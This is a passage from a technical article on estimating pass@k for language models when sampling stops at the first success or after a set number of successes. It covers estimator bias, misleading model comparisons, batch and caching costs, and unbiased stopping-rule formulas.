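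They derive this ratio as the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the value of p that makes the observed results most probable. The derivation is correct, but a maximum likelihood estimate can be biased. The first three attempts are a fixed sample and contribute p on average. Later successes then add

p × (q³/4 + q⁴/5 + … + q^19/20).

At p = 0.1, the expected estimate is 0.179. The minimum of three attempts reduces the bias; if sampling could stop after the first attempt, the expected estimate would be 0.251. The estimate averages 0.526 at p = 0.5 and 0.802 at p = 0.8, so the bias hardly matters for questions that a model usually gets right.

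The bias peaks at about 0.083, near p = 0.15, so it can raise a model's average by about eight points at most, and only if nearly all the questions have p close to 0.15. On the hard coding questions, Yang and colleagues report 20.7% for Llama2-70B-Chat, which they tested with early stopping, and 14.2% for Llama2-13B-Chat, which got 20 attempts per question. The bias could in principle account for that 6.5-point gap, but if the questions vary realistically in difficulty, it would explain only part of it. On the hard mathematics questions, the figures are 23.2% and 8.1%, and that gap is too wide for the bias alone to explain.

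They acknowledge that early stopping might make the estimates slightly less accurate, but consider the savings on paid calls worth it. That seems reasonable for the strongest closed models, which answered most questions correctly. It is harder to defend when comparing a model tested this way with one that got 20 attempts, because only the first model's score is inflated.

The bias can go in either direction for their main metric, the chance that a model solves the easy question given that it solved the hard one. They average the estimates for the easy questions, weighted by the estimates for the hard ones. Suppose half the pairs have success chances of 0.9 (easy) and 0.8 (hard), and the other half have 0.2 and 0.1. The true score is 0.822, but the stopped estimates give 0.787, because inflating the 0.1 gives more weight to the pairs on which the model does badly. If every pair had chances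 of 0.2 and 0.1, the stopped estimates would instead raise the score from 0.20 to 0.28.

### Putting N and S into the standard estimator

For pass@k with k above 1, the tempting shortcut is to call the usual function with n = N and c = S. There are three cases, assuming that k is no larger than the cap:

- If the first success came on attempt t, and t is at most k, there are fewer than k failures and the function returns 1.
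- If the first success came later, the share of all-failure groups is C(t − 1, k)/C(t, k) = (t − k)/t, and the function returns k/t.
- If the model never solved the problem, the function returns 0.

The unbiased solved-by-attempt score for these cases is 1, 0 and 0. So the whole error comes from giving partial credit to successes that arrived after attempt k, like the 0.667 for problem B at k = 2. The expected value is

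1 − q^k + k × p × (q^k/(k + 1) + … + q^(m − 1)/m).

For p = 0.1, m = 10 and k = 5, the true pass@5 is 0.410. The partial credit adds 5 × 0.0321 = 0.160, for a total of 0.570.

| k | True pass@k | Expected result with N and S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.461 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.570 |
| 8 | 0.570 | 0.639 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.651 |

At k = 1 the function returns S/N, so the first row repeats the error from averaging success rates. At k = m the result is exact, because no attempts follow attempt k. An evaluator who checks the code by comparing pass@10 with the share of problems solved will therefore find that they agree, and can easily miss the mistake.

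The biased curve also understates how much pass@k grows with k. Between k = 1 and k = 10, true pass@k rises by a factor of 6.5, while the biased curve rises by a factor of 2.8. The model fails nine out of ten attempts, but a reader of the biased curve would conclude that it is fairly reliable and gains little from repeated attempts.

For k above the cap, the usual code returns 1 for every problem, solved or not, and the benchmark score is 100%.

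A check that rejects problems with fewer than k attempts prevents this, but on a stopped log it also rejects the problems the model solved quickly. On a benchmark where half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.05, with a cap of ten attempts, true pass@5 is 0.597. Entering N and S for every problem gives 0.666. Dropping the problems with fewer than five attempts lowers the score to 0.238, because about 93% of the remaining problems are hard ones.

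### Dividing all successes by all attempts

Pooling divides total successes by total attempts over the whole benchmark, instead of computing a ratio for each problem. If every problem has the same p, the pooled ratio converges to p as the number of problems grows, whatever the cap. This is because attempt j happens only if the first j − 1 attempts fail, which has probability q^(j − 1), and it then succeeds with probability p. Summing over all j shows that the expected number of successes is p times the expected number of attempts.

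The pooled ratio still has a small upward bias when there are few problems. For sampling without a cap until r successes, *Estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms with guaranteed accuracy* (2025) gives the average of 1/(A − 1) as p/(r − 1), where A is the total number of attempts and r is at least 2. So (r − 1)/(A − 1) is unbiased, and the pooled ratio r/A is never below it. With 100 problems at p = 0.1, the pooled ratio averages 0.1009, which is close enough for most purposes. With a single problem, it is the same as S/N and averages 0.256.

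Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, and then pooling gives a score that is too low. These are the expected totals for 100 problems from the same mixed benchmark, with a cap of ten:

| Problems | p | Successes | Attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 easier | 0.5 | 49.95 | 99.9 |
| 50 harder | 0.05 | 20.06 | 401.3 |
| All 100 | 0.275 on average | 70.01 | 501.2 |

The pooled rate is 70.01/501.2 = 0.140, about half the true pass@1 of 0.275, because the harder half of the benchmark accounts for 80% of the attempts. In general, the pooled rate tends towards a weighted average of the problems' p values, where each problem's weight is its expected number of attempts, (1 − q^m)/p. This weight falls as p rises, so harder problems count more.

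A higher cap increases the bias because nearly all the extra attempts go to hard problems. On this benchmark, the pooled rate is 0.275 with a cap of 1, 0.246 with a cap of 2, 0.185 with a cap of 5 and 0.140 with a cap of 10. Without a cap it is 0.091, which is the harmonic mean of 0.5 and 0.05.

Averaging S/N on the same benchmark gives 0.412, which is far too high, while the other method's estimate is far too low. Their midpoint, 0.276, is about right only by coincidence. When every problem has p = 0.1, the midpoint is 0.168.

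The same difficulty arises with other rules that give hard problems more attempts. Kazdan and colleagues always make the next attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. They point out that an earlier method, which sorts problems by observed success ratio, doesn't suit this rule because the ratios differ in precision. The ratios are also biased. At some point under this rule, every problem has exactly one success. Each ratio is then 1/T, and its average is p × ln(1/p)/q, the uncapped value from before. Kazdan and colleagues avoid both issues by fitting a beta-binomial model to the counts.

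### How the wrong model comes out ahead

These biases shift models' scores by different amounts, depending on how each model's successes are spread over the problems, so they also distort comparisons between models.

Suppose model A has p = 0.35 on every problem. Model B has p = 0.8 on half of the problems and can't solve the rest. B is better at pass@1, with 0.40 against 0.35. With a cap of ten, the expected scores are:

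| Method | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True pass@1 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| Share solved on the first attempt | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| Average of S/N | 0.564 | 0.446 |
| All successes over all attempts | 0.350 | 0.089 |

(The last row is for a large benchmark.)

Averaging S/N puts A ahead by almost 12 points. A often fails at first and succeeds a little later, so it gets partial credit on many problems. B either succeeds almost at once or never, so it gets little extra credit on either kind of problem. Pooling also puts A ahead, but this time because B makes ten attempts on every problem it can't solve, and those failures far outnumber its successes.

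More data doesn't help. With 100 problems, the difference between the two S/N averages has a standard deviation of 0.037, so a gap of 0.118 is more than three standard deviations. The evaluator would almost always pick the wrong model, and the result would be statistically significant. Comparing the shares solved on the first attempt is much noisier. With 100 problems, the evaluator would pick the right model only about four times in five, but this method becomes more reliable as the benchmark grows.

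A has the higher pass@k from k = 2 onwards (0.578 against 0.480 at k = 2), so an evaluator who plans to use several attempts per problem should prefer A. But a score labelled pass@1 shouldn't include the benefit of later attempts.

### A stopped dataset in a study of scaling

Schaeffer and colleagues mention a case from their own work in an appendix. They used two existing datasets to study how success rates grow with the number of attempts. One contained 10,000 independent attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. The other came from repeated attempts to elicit harmful answers, and its creators had sampled each prompt in batches of 60 until the first success or 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues used the standard estimator for both datasets.

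Schaeffer and colleagues concede in the appendix that the phrase "independent attempts" is "not fully correct" for the second dataset, but they call the difference "a second-order correction" to the main story and say it changes none of their theorems or main figures. They do suspect that it explains why their two estimates of each power law's exponent agree less well for the stopped dataset than for the mathematics problems. One estimate comes from fitting a line to pass@k on logarithmic axes, and the other from fitting a distribution to the values of p. As a remedy, they suggest a beta-negative-binomial model with a correction for the cap. The formula they derive gives the probability of a certain number of failures before a set number of successes, and doesn't yet include that correction.

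They are clearly right about the theorems, which concern the true values of p and not how anyone estimates them. The effect on the numbers depends on what the log recorded, and the appendix doesn't specify whether the counts included further successes in the final batch. If they did, the bias is milder. Write Q = q^60 for the chance that a whole batch fails. Batch b takes place with probability Q^(b − 1), and then adds 60p successes on average to a record of 60b attempts. The expected success ratio for a prompt is therefore

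p × (1 + Q/2 + Q²/3 + …),

up to the last batch. The bracket is almost exactly 1 for a prompt with p = 0.1, because the first batch nearly always contains a success. At p = 0.01 the expected ratio is 0.0145, and at p = 0.001 it is 0.0030, three times the true value. If the log instead ended at the first success, the ratios would be 0.047 and 0.0069.

Either way, the relative error is largest for prompts where attempts almost never succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the distribution of p near zero determines the exponent, so their suspicion is plausible, though the appendix includes no test of it.

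As a rough calculation of the bias, suppose that −log(pass@k) is 3.6 × k^(−0.4), close to the curve fitted for GPT-4o, and that the record of attempts ended at each first success. The true pass@1 would be 0.027, but the standard estimator would report about 0.09, more than three times the true value. At the cap of k = 10,000, the estimate would be exact. A straight line through these two estimates on logarithmic axes would have an exponent of about 0.35 instead of 0.40, which is a modest error.

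## How much early stopping saves and what information it gives up

Evaluators put up with these complications to save money. How much they save depends mostly on how many of the problems are easy.

### The expected number of attempts

Since attempt j takes place with probability q^(j − 1), the expected number of attempts on one problem is

1 + q + q² + … + q^(m − 1) = (1 − q^m)/p.

With a cap of ten:

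| p | Expected attempts | Saving against ten fixed attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 8.0 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 4% |
| 0 | 10 | none |

Attempt j + 1 goes only to the problems still unsolved after j attempts, a fraction 1 − pass@j of the benchmark. The expected number of attempts per problem is therefore the sum of 1 − pass@j for j from 0 to m − 1, where pass@0 is 0. Meir and colleagues derive the same sum for a run that goes through the benchmark in rounds.

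When each problem gets at most m attempts, the expected share saved by stopping at the first correct answer is the average of pass@0, pass@1, …, pass@(m − 1), because attempt j + 1 is skipped if any of the first j is correct. Since pass@j rises with j, the saving can't exceed pass@m. If a model solves 20% of a benchmark within a limit of ten attempts per problem, stopping early saves at most 20% of the attempts.

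On the mixed benchmark from the last section, with 50 problems at p = 0.5 and 50 at p = 0.05, early stopping cuts the number of attempts by about half, from 1,000 to 501. About 30 problems stay unsolved, and they use 300 of the 501 attempts, or 60%.

With a cap of 100, the same benchmark needs about 1,094 attempts instead of 10,000, because the model eventually solves nearly every problem. If it could never solve the harder half, the benchmark would need 5,100 attempts, a saving of 49%. So at a high cap the saving depends mainly on how many problems the model can't solve at all, which the evaluator usually doesn't know beforehand.

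### What the same number of attempts could buy

An evaluator who only wants pass@10 loses nothing by stopping early with a cap of ten, and can use the saved attempts for a second, independent early-stopped run. On the mixed benchmark, two such runs use about 1,002 attempts, almost the same as one run with a fixed ten attempts per problem. Averaging their pass@10 estimates lowers the standard deviation from 3.5 points to 2.5.

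The comparison is less favourable when the alternative is a large fixed sample on each problem. Suppose an evaluator has n attempts to spend on a single problem and wants pass@k, written P for short. One plan is to make early-stopped runs with cap k over and over, score each run 1 or 0, and average the scores. Each run costs P/p attempts on average, so n attempts pay for about pn/P runs. A single score has variance P(1 − P), and dividing by the number of runs gives

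P² × (1 − P)/(pn).

The other plan is to make n fixed attempts and apply the standard estimator. By the approximation from Walder and Karkhanis, its variance is about k² × p × q^(2k − 1)/n. For k = 10 and n = 1,000:

| p | True pass@10 | Standard deviation, repeated stopped runs | Standard deviation, standard estimator | Ratio of variances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.0288 | 0.0287 | 1.00 |
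| 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.0385 | 0.0368 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.0014 | 0.0003 | 20 |

At p = 0.01 with a cap of ten attempts, about nine runs in ten reach the cap even with early stopping, and ten attempts rarely contain a second success. Scoring each run 1 or 0 therefore discards almost no information.

At p = 0.5, 1,000 attempts are enough for about 500 runs, and each run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing. The evaluator will probably see no failed runs and report a pass@10 of exactly 1. The standard estimator instead uses the share of attempts that succeeded, about half, to estimate how rare ten failures in a row are.

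Both errors are far below one percentage point, so the 20-fold gap between them is small in absolute terms. It matters when studying the failure rate itself, for instance by plotting 1 − pass@k on a logarithmic axis.

The attempts in the first plan are as informative as those in the second. Together, the repeated runs make up n independent attempts at one problem. If the evaluator fixed n in advance, they can ignore where each run ended and apply the standard estimator to the whole sequence. The first plan loses information because it reduces each run to a 1 or a 0.

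An ordinary early-stopped run has no such remedy, because it never samples a solved problem again. At p = 0.1 with a cap of ten, it uses 6.5 attempts on average but estimates pass@1 no more precisely than a single attempt would. Making the same number of attempts regardless of results would cut the variance by a factor of 6.5.

### Which problem to attempt next

When the total budget is too small to finish the benchmark, the order of attempts matters. In January 2026, Meir and colleagues proposed Reset-and-Discard, which makes one attempt at each unsolved problem per round. They evaluate it with coverage@cost, the average number of distinct problems solved for a given total budget of attempts, tokens or dollars.

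A failure is evidence that a problem is hard. On the mixed benchmark, a first attempt at a random problem succeeds 27.5% of the time. If each later attempt is made only when all earlier ones failed, the second succeeds 20.5% of the time, the third 14.8% and the tenth 5.1%. An evaluator who wants to solve as many problems as possible should therefore spend the next attempt on the unsolved problem with the fewest failures.

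Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose the evaluator gives a problem up to τ attempts, leaves earlier if one succeeds, and then moves on to a fresh problem. The expected number of attempts per solved problem is the expected cost of a visit divided by the chance that the visit solves the problem:

(sum of 1 − pass@j for j from 0 to τ − 1) / pass@τ.

Meir and colleagues prove that the number of attempts per solved problem never falls as τ grows, whatever the distribution of p, so τ = 1 is the best choice. On the mixed benchmark, the number is 1/0.275 = 3.6 at τ = 1, 4.1 at τ = 2 and 7.2 at τ = 10. The proof assumes a perfect grader, independent attempts and an endless supply of fresh problems. On a finite benchmark, the policy becomes greedy and always picks an unsolved problem with the fewest failures. The proof also assumes that every attempt uses the same amount of compute, which matters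 once prompts get long.

#### The HumanEval test

To test Reset-and-Discard, Meir and colleagues had each of three models attempt all 164 HumanEval problems 100 times, and saved every grade. They then shuffled the problems and attempts 100 times and replayed each shuffle under Reset-and-Discard and under a baseline that stayed on each problem until the model solved it. For all three models, Reset-and-Discard had higher average coverage until both policies had solved everything the model could solve.

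The baseline is weak because few evaluators would keep sampling one problem without limit before trying most of the others. The gap is widest at small budgets. After 164 attempts, Reset-and-Discard has tried each problem once, just as a fixed-sample run with n = 1 does. In a further test on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B had a budget equal to one attempt per problem and reached 93.2% coverage with Reset-and-Discard and 25.1% with the baseline. An ordinary single run of the benchmark would also give about 93%.

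Another experiment in the paper gives a fairer comparison, apparently by accident. It varies the number of attempts per visit on HumanEval. With eight attempts per visit, Llama 3.1 8B covered only 10.7% of the problems in 164 attempts. A run that left each problem at the first success would have covered more. The model solves 63.9% of problems on the first attempt, so such a run would average at most 1 + 7 × 0.361 = 3.5 attempts per visit. It would reach at least 46 problems and solve about 30 of them on the first attempt, which is 18% of the benchmark. The reported coverage is consistent with runs that made all eight attempts regardless of success.

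If so, the row for visits of two attempts, at a budget of 328, is an ordinary fixed-sample run with n = 2. It covers 73.1% of the problems, while Reset-and-Discard covers 80.0% with the same budget. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures are 88.8% and 94.1%. Reset-and-Discard's gains of five to seven points here are much smaller than its gains over the baseline.

In the same data, Llama 3.1 8B leaves 36.1% of problems unsolved after one attempt and 26.9% after two, so early stopping with a cap of three uses an average of 1 + 0.361 + 0.269 = 1.63 attempts per problem instead of 3.

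Meir and colleagues also compare the small model under Reset-and-Discard with larger models under the baseline. For the same number of attempts, the small model has higher coverage than Llama 3.3 70B until coverage reaches about 90%. But only the small model uses the better order of attempts, so the comparison is little help in deciding which model to buy.

#### The exponent

In many datasets, 1 − pass@k falls roughly as k^(−α) for large k. If α is below 1, the expected number of attempts needed to solve a random problem is infinite, because a few problems have extremely small p. Coverage under the baseline then grows only as the budget to the power α. With α = 0.34, doubling the budget increases the number of solved problems by about 27%. Under Reset-and-Discard, coverage grows in proportion to the budget as long as untried problems remain, which is the first 164 attempts on a benchmark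 of 164 problems.

Another way to estimate α is to divide the number of problems still open after round n by the number solved in the next round. If the values of p follow a beta distribution, this ratio rises linearly with n, with slope 1/α. Meir and colleagues fitted the line to the first 15 rounds for Llama 3.1 8B and got α = 0.34 ± 0.01, the same as from fitting pass@k directly. Both fits use the same saved grades, so their agreement supports the shortcut but is not an independent measurement of α. The two larger models solved nearly every problem in a few rounds, which left too few open problems to fit the line.

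### When the budget runs out midway

Suppose the evaluator has 250 attempts for the 100 problems of the mixed benchmark, with a cap of ten per problem, and shuffles the problems first. Working through the problems one at a time finishes about 50 and solves about 35. Dividing the attempts evenly, with two or three per problem regardless of the results, solves about 47. Going in rounds solves about 53.

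Under the first order, every finished problem has either been solved or failed all ten attempts, so the share solved among finished problems estimates pass@10. The evaluator should leave out the problem that was in progress when the budget ran out. The estimate is exactly unbiased if the problems are taken in random order and the budget is at least m, even though an interrupted problem is more likely to be a hard one.

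To see why, suppose exactly n problems finished. Swapping any two of them leaves the total number of attempts unchanged, so the same n problems would still have finished. Each finished problem therefore has the same expected score as the first. The first problem always finishes, and its expected score is pass@m.

For example, suppose every problem has p = 0.5, with a cap of two attempts per problem and a total budget of two attempts, so pass@2 is 0.75. If the first attempt succeeds, the second goes to another problem and either solves it or leaves it unfinished, so the share of finished problems that are solved is 1. If the first attempt fails, the second goes to the same problem, and the share averages 0.5. The overall average is 0.75, equal to pass@2.

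Going slightly over budget to finish the interrupted problem lowers the average to 0.6875, because that problem always started with a failure. With dozens of finished problems, the error is under one percentage point.

Two other mistakes are more serious. Counting the untouched problems as failures turns a pass@10 of 70% into about 35%. Skipping the shuffle can raise the score instead. If the file lists the easier problems first, the budget covers all 50 of them and about 19 hard ones, and about 84% of the problems covered are solved.

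Sampling in rounds can't estimate pass@10 on this budget, because no problem gets ten attempts. It can estimate pass@1 and pass@2 on the full benchmark, since 250 attempts always cover two rounds of 100. The third round always starts but may not finish. Reporting pass@3 only when it finishes would select runs in which the model happened to solve more problems early, leaving fewer to attempt.

If two problems each have p = 0.5 and the budget is three attempts in total, the second round finishes unless both first attempts fail. In the runs where it finishes, the average share of problems solved is 0.833, while pass@2 is 0.75.

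The Kaplan-Meier estimate removes this bias if the evaluator shuffles the unsolved problems before each round. The number of attempts left for the last round is known before it starts, so the problems attempted in that round are a random sample of the unsolved ones. In the two-problem case, when both first attempts fail, the remaining attempt goes to one of the two problems at random and the estimate is 1 or 0, averaging 0.5. Including these runs brings the overall average back to 0.75.

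An evaluator with a limited budget should sample the problems in rounds to collect solutions or to measure pass@k at small k. To measure pass@k at the cap, the evaluator should instead finish a random subset of the problems. Forecasting success at very large k calls for extra attempts on the hard problems.

### From attempts to dollars

AI providers charge by the token, which is a word or fragment of a word. In early December 2026, the standard rates for both GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list) and Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic's *Pricing* page) were $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, an attempt with a 2,000-token prompt and 10,000 tokens of output costs $0.016 + $0.40 = $0.416.

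Both companies charge half price for batch requests, which customers submit together in a file and collect later. OpenAI's *Batch API* guide lists evaluations first among the uses. The discount changes the arithmetic of stopping, because an evaluator who submits all ten attempts at once pays for the equivalent of five at the standard rate. Attempting one at a time and stopping early is cheaper only if it takes fewer than five attempts on average, so the break-even point is where

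(1 − q^10)/p = 5,

or p of about 0.17. For harder problems, one batch of ten costs less than stopping.

On the mixed benchmark, stopping early costs 501 standard-price attempts and the batch costs the equivalent of 500. The batch also provides ten attempts at every problem, enough for the standard estimator at any k up to 10, so an evaluator who can use either option has no reason to stop early.

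#### Stopping between batches

An evaluator can also do both, by submitting a batch, removing the solved problems and submitting the rest again. Several attempts per batch reduce the number of rounds. These are the expected costs for the mixed benchmark, with at most ten attempts per problem:

| Plan | Batches in sequence | Attempts | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten at once, standard price | none | 1,000 | $416 |
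| One at a time, standard price | none | 501 | $208 |
| Ten at once, batch price | 1 | 1,000 | $208 |
| Three, then seven if unsolved | 2 | 644 | $134 |
| Five rounds of two | 5 | 545 | $113 |
| Ten rounds of one | 10 | 501 | $104 |

Two rounds of batches achieve about 70% of the saving that ten would. Eight more rounds would save another $30 but require waiting for each round to finish. OpenAI allows each batch up to 24 hours, though many finish sooner, so ten rounds could take ten days. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing* guide, most batches finish within an hour, so ten rounds would take about a working day. Batch size is rarely a constraint, since OpenAI accepts 50,000 requests per batch and Anthropic accepts 100,000.

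Cancelling a batch as soon as the first successes arrive is a poor substitute for separate rounds. It ends the unfinished attempts at every other problem in the file, and OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* says customers still pay for completed work.

As an intermediate option, OpenAI discounts background requests to GPT-6.2 Astra by 30% with a two-hour completion window and 40% with an eight-hour window. Ten rounds with the two-hour window would take at most about 20 hours and cost about $146 on this benchmark. The break-even p against a single half-price batch of ten falls from 0.17 to about 0.08 with the two-hour window and 0.04 with the eight-hour window.

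#### Long prompts and caching

Providers also discount recently processed prompts kept in a cache. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt for five minutes and 0.025 times that price to read it back. The saving is under two cents per attempt for a 2,000-token prompt, but it is larger than the cost of the output for a coding task with 100,000 tokens of source code in the prompt.

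With 10,000 output tokens, the first attempt at such a task costs $1.00 for the prompt and $0.40 for the output. Each later attempt costs $0.42 if it starts before the cache expires. Ten attempts at each of the 100 mixed problems then cost $518, while stopping each problem at its first correct answer costs about $309. Early stopping skips 50% of the attempts but saves only 40% of the money, because it never skips the more expensive first attempt.

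Sampling in rounds can lose the caching discount. If a round takes longer than the cache lasts, every attempt costs the full $0.80 for input plus $0.40 for output, and 501 attempts cost about $601. The fixed-sample run costs less, even though it makes twice as many attempts. Storing the prompt for an hour costs twice the input price and helps only if the next round begins before the hour is up. Anthropic's *Batch processing* guide suggests the one-hour option for batches because they can take longer than five minutes.

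Meir and colleagues simulated a similar handicap on GSM8K by letting the baseline keep its cache while Reset-and-Discard reprocessed the prompt every time. Given 11,516 seconds of computing, Llama 3.1 8B still covered 95.6% of the problems with Reset-and-Discard, compared with 50.0% with the baseline. GSM8K questions are a few sentences long and take little time to reprocess, so the result can't be extrapolated to tasks with a whole code repository in the prompt.

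#### When hard problems take longer attempts

Failed attempts may use more tokens than successful ones, but on a single problem this doesn't change the percentage saved. Whether the run makes another attempt depends only on the results of earlier ones, so the expected cost is the expected number of attempts times the average cost of one attempt, with or without early stopping.

The saving also depends on how compute per attempt varies between problems. Suppose each attempt uses one unit of compute on the easier half of the mixed benchmark and three units on the harder half. Ten fixed attempts per problem then use 500 + 1,500 = 2,000 units, and an early-stopped run uses 100 + 1,204 = 1,304. The saving drops from 50% to 35% because early stopping mostly removes attempts at easy problems, which now use less compute each.

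Differences in attempt length instead increase Reset-and-Discard's savings over its own baseline, because the attempts it avoids or postpones are mostly on hard problems. Meir and colleagues ran the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b on HumanEval at two levels of reasoning effort. To reach the same coverage as Reset-and-Discard, the baseline needed about twice as many output tokens at low effort and about four times as many at medium effort.

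## Stopping rules that save attempts and keep estimates unbiased

If sampling stops at the first success, the pass@1 estimate uses only one attempt per problem. Sampling a little longer on each problem can give much better estimates of pass@k at small k while still skipping many attempts. Each such stopping rule needs its own formula, but all the formulas can be derived with the same method.

### Averaging over the possible orders

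The crude solved-by-attempt score for pass@k is 1 if any of the first k attempts succeeded and 0 if they all failed. It is unbiased, but it ignores everything after attempt k.

Now suppose the evaluator leaves each problem at its second success, and one problem ends on attempt 5. The fifth attempt succeeded, and the other success came somewhere in the first four. That leaves four possible orders, with these crude scores:

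| Order of results | Score for pass@1 | Score for pass@3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| correct, wrong, wrong, wrong, correct | 1 | 1 |
| wrong, correct, wrong, wrong, correct | 0 | 1 |
| wrong, wrong, correct, wrong, correct | 0 | 1 |
| wrong, wrong, wrong, correct, correct | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The improved estimator gives the averages, 0.25 for pass@1 and 0.75 for pass@3, whichever of the four orders happened. Dividing successes by attempts would give 0.4 for pass@1, and the standard estimator with n = 5 and c = 2 would give 0.9 for pass@3.

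The averages are unbiased because all four orders have the same probability, p² × q³, at every p. The evaluator can therefore take a plain average without knowing p. Replacing each score in a group of equally likely orders with the group's average doesn't change the expected value, and it can only lower the variance because it removes the variation within the group. Statisticians call this step the Rao-Blackwell method, and *An improved estimator of the mean for a sequential binomial sampling plan* uses it for a family of rules that includes stopping at a preset number of successes.

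*Unbiased estimates for certain binomial sampling problems with applications* (Girshick, Mosteller and Savage, 1946) showed how to count the orders of successes and failures for general stopping rules. The estimate of p uses the count of orders that begin with a success. To extend it to pass@k, the evaluator counts all orders with a success anywhere in the first k attempts.

The method works for any rule that uses only the results so far on that problem and is certain to stop eventually. Every run must also continue at least until its first success or attempt k, whichever comes first, because the crude score is unknown before then. The rule can ignore the order of earlier results and use only the counts. Medin, Murray-Bruce and colleagues (2018) point out in *Beyond Binomial and Negative Binomial* that all orders with the same counts are equally likely, so a rule gains nothing by treating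 them differently.

It is easy to make mistakes when counting orders by hand. Tarafdar and colleagues tabulate the estimates of p for a coin tossed until it shows three heads or five tails. An evaluator using the same rule would stop sampling a problem after three successes or five failures. Two of their eight entries are wrong. When the third head comes after four tails, 5 of the 15 possible orders begin with a head, so the estimate should be 1/3, but the table gives 1. When it comes after three tails, the estimate should be 4/10, but the table gives 6/10. For a fair coin, the printed entries would average 0.609 instead of 0.5. Computing the probability-weighted average of the estimates at one or two values of p, and comparing it with p, catches this kind of mistake.

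### Stopping at the r-th success

The idea of sampling until a preset number of successes comes from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, Haldane (1945) considered counting 1,000 blood corpuscles to find how common one type is. The result might be 20 ± 1.3 percent for a common type or 1 ± 0.31 percent for a rare one. The first estimate is more precise than most purposes need, while the second can't be told apart from an estimate of 2 percent.

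Counting until r corpuscles of the chosen type turn up makes the relative error much more similar for common and rare types. With r = 100, the error is about 9% for a type with a true frequency of 20% and about 10% for one with a frequency of 1%. This means counting about 500 corpuscles for the common type and 10,000 for the rare one.

For a language model, suppose the r-th success comes on attempt N. The last attempt is a success, and the other r − 1 successes can be anywhere among the first N − 1 attempts, so there are C(N − 1, r − 1) possible orders. If the first k attempts all failed, those r − 1 successes must fit into the remaining N − 1 − k places, which allows C(N − 1 − k, r − 1) orders. The unbiased estimate of pass@k is therefore

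1 − C(N − 1 − k, r − 1) / C(N − 1, r − 1),

where the upper count is 0 if the successes don't fit, that is, if N − r is below k. At k = 1 this simplifies to

(r − 1) / (N − 1),

for r of at least 2. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that this ratio is unbiased. For r = 2 and N = 5, the two formulas give pass@1 = 1/4 and pass@3 = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, the same as counting the orders by hand.

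The formula equals the standard estimator with n = N − 1 and c = r − 1, which is easier to remember. The evaluator can therefore delete the final success and use the ordinary code. The last attempt's grade was known in advance because the run could only end on a success. The code must accept n below k here, although it should reject such samples when the sample size is fixed. If the first two attempts both succeed and r = 2, deleting the second leaves n = 1 and c = 1, and the usual code correctly returns 1 for pass@3.

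With r = 1, deleting the only success leaves N − 1 failures, so the code returns 0 if N − 1 is at least k and 1 otherwise. This is the same as the solved-by-attempt score, which confirms that no better estimator exists when sampling stops at the first success.

#### Adding a cap

The run also needs a cap of m attempts per problem. Without a cap, the expected number of attempts on a problem is r/p, which is 2,000 for r = 2 and p = 0.001, and sampling never stops on a problem that the model can't solve.

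If a problem reaches the cap of m attempts with c < r successes, those successes could have occurred in any order, because none of them would have ended the run early. The standard estimator then applies unchanged, with n = m. If the r-th success comes on attempt m, the evaluator still has to delete it.

Here are all the possible results for r = 2, m = 4 and p = 0.2:

| Result | Chance | Estimate of pass@1 | Estimate of pass@2 |
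| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second success on attempt 2 | 0.0400 | 1 | 1 |
| Second success on attempt 3 | 0.0640 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second success on attempt 4 | 0.0768 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One success in four attempts | 0.4096 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| No success in four attempts | 0.4096 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.200 | 0.360 |

Both averages match the true values, 0.2 and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Dividing successes by attempts would give an average of 0.223, a smaller error than with r = 1, where the same mistake at the same cap gives 0.348.

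Waiting for a second success adds few attempts on hard problems. At p = 0.05 with a cap of ten, it raises the expected number of attempts from 8.0 to 9.7 and cuts the variance of the pass@1 estimate by a factor of almost seven. A run that first succeeds on attempt 7 gives a pass@1 estimate of 0 if it stops there (r = 1), but if it continues until a second success (r = 2), it usually reaches the cap and gives 1/10. At p = 0.5, the expected number of attempts doubles from 2 to 4, and the variance falls by a factor of 2.6.

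#### How precise the estimate is

Haldane gives the approximate variance of the pass@1 estimate from a single uncapped record as r(N − r)/(N²(N − 1)). For r = 2 and N = 5 it is 0.06, a standard deviation of 0.24 on an estimate of 0.25. Estimates with r = 2 are therefore very imprecise for any one problem, but they are useful when averaged over a benchmark.

Medin and colleagues note that the standard deviation stays proportional to p only if r is at least 3. With r = 2 and no cap, the exact variance is p² × (ln(1/p)/q − 1). The standard deviation is 1.25 times p at p = 0.1 and 1.9 times p at p = 0.01, so the relative error grows slowly as problems get harder.

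*Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) reviews work that estimates p by (r − 1)/N, instead of Haldane's (r − 1)/(N − 1), and shows how often the estimate falls within a chosen factor of p. In the running example, it gives 0.2 instead of 0.25. It is always a little below Haldane's unbiased estimate, so it is biased low.

An uncapped run can also estimate 1/p, the average number of attempts per success, which someone paying for solutions may want to know. N/r is an unbiased estimate of 1/p because r successes take r/p attempts on average, but a cap makes it biased. Tarafdar and colleagues note that a fixed sample has no unbiased estimate of 1/p. In the example with r = 2 and N = 5, N/r gives 2.5 attempts per success, while the estimate of p is 0.25, whose reciprocal is 4. Both estimates are unbiased despite this mismatch, because the average of a reciprocal differs from the reciprocal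 of an average.
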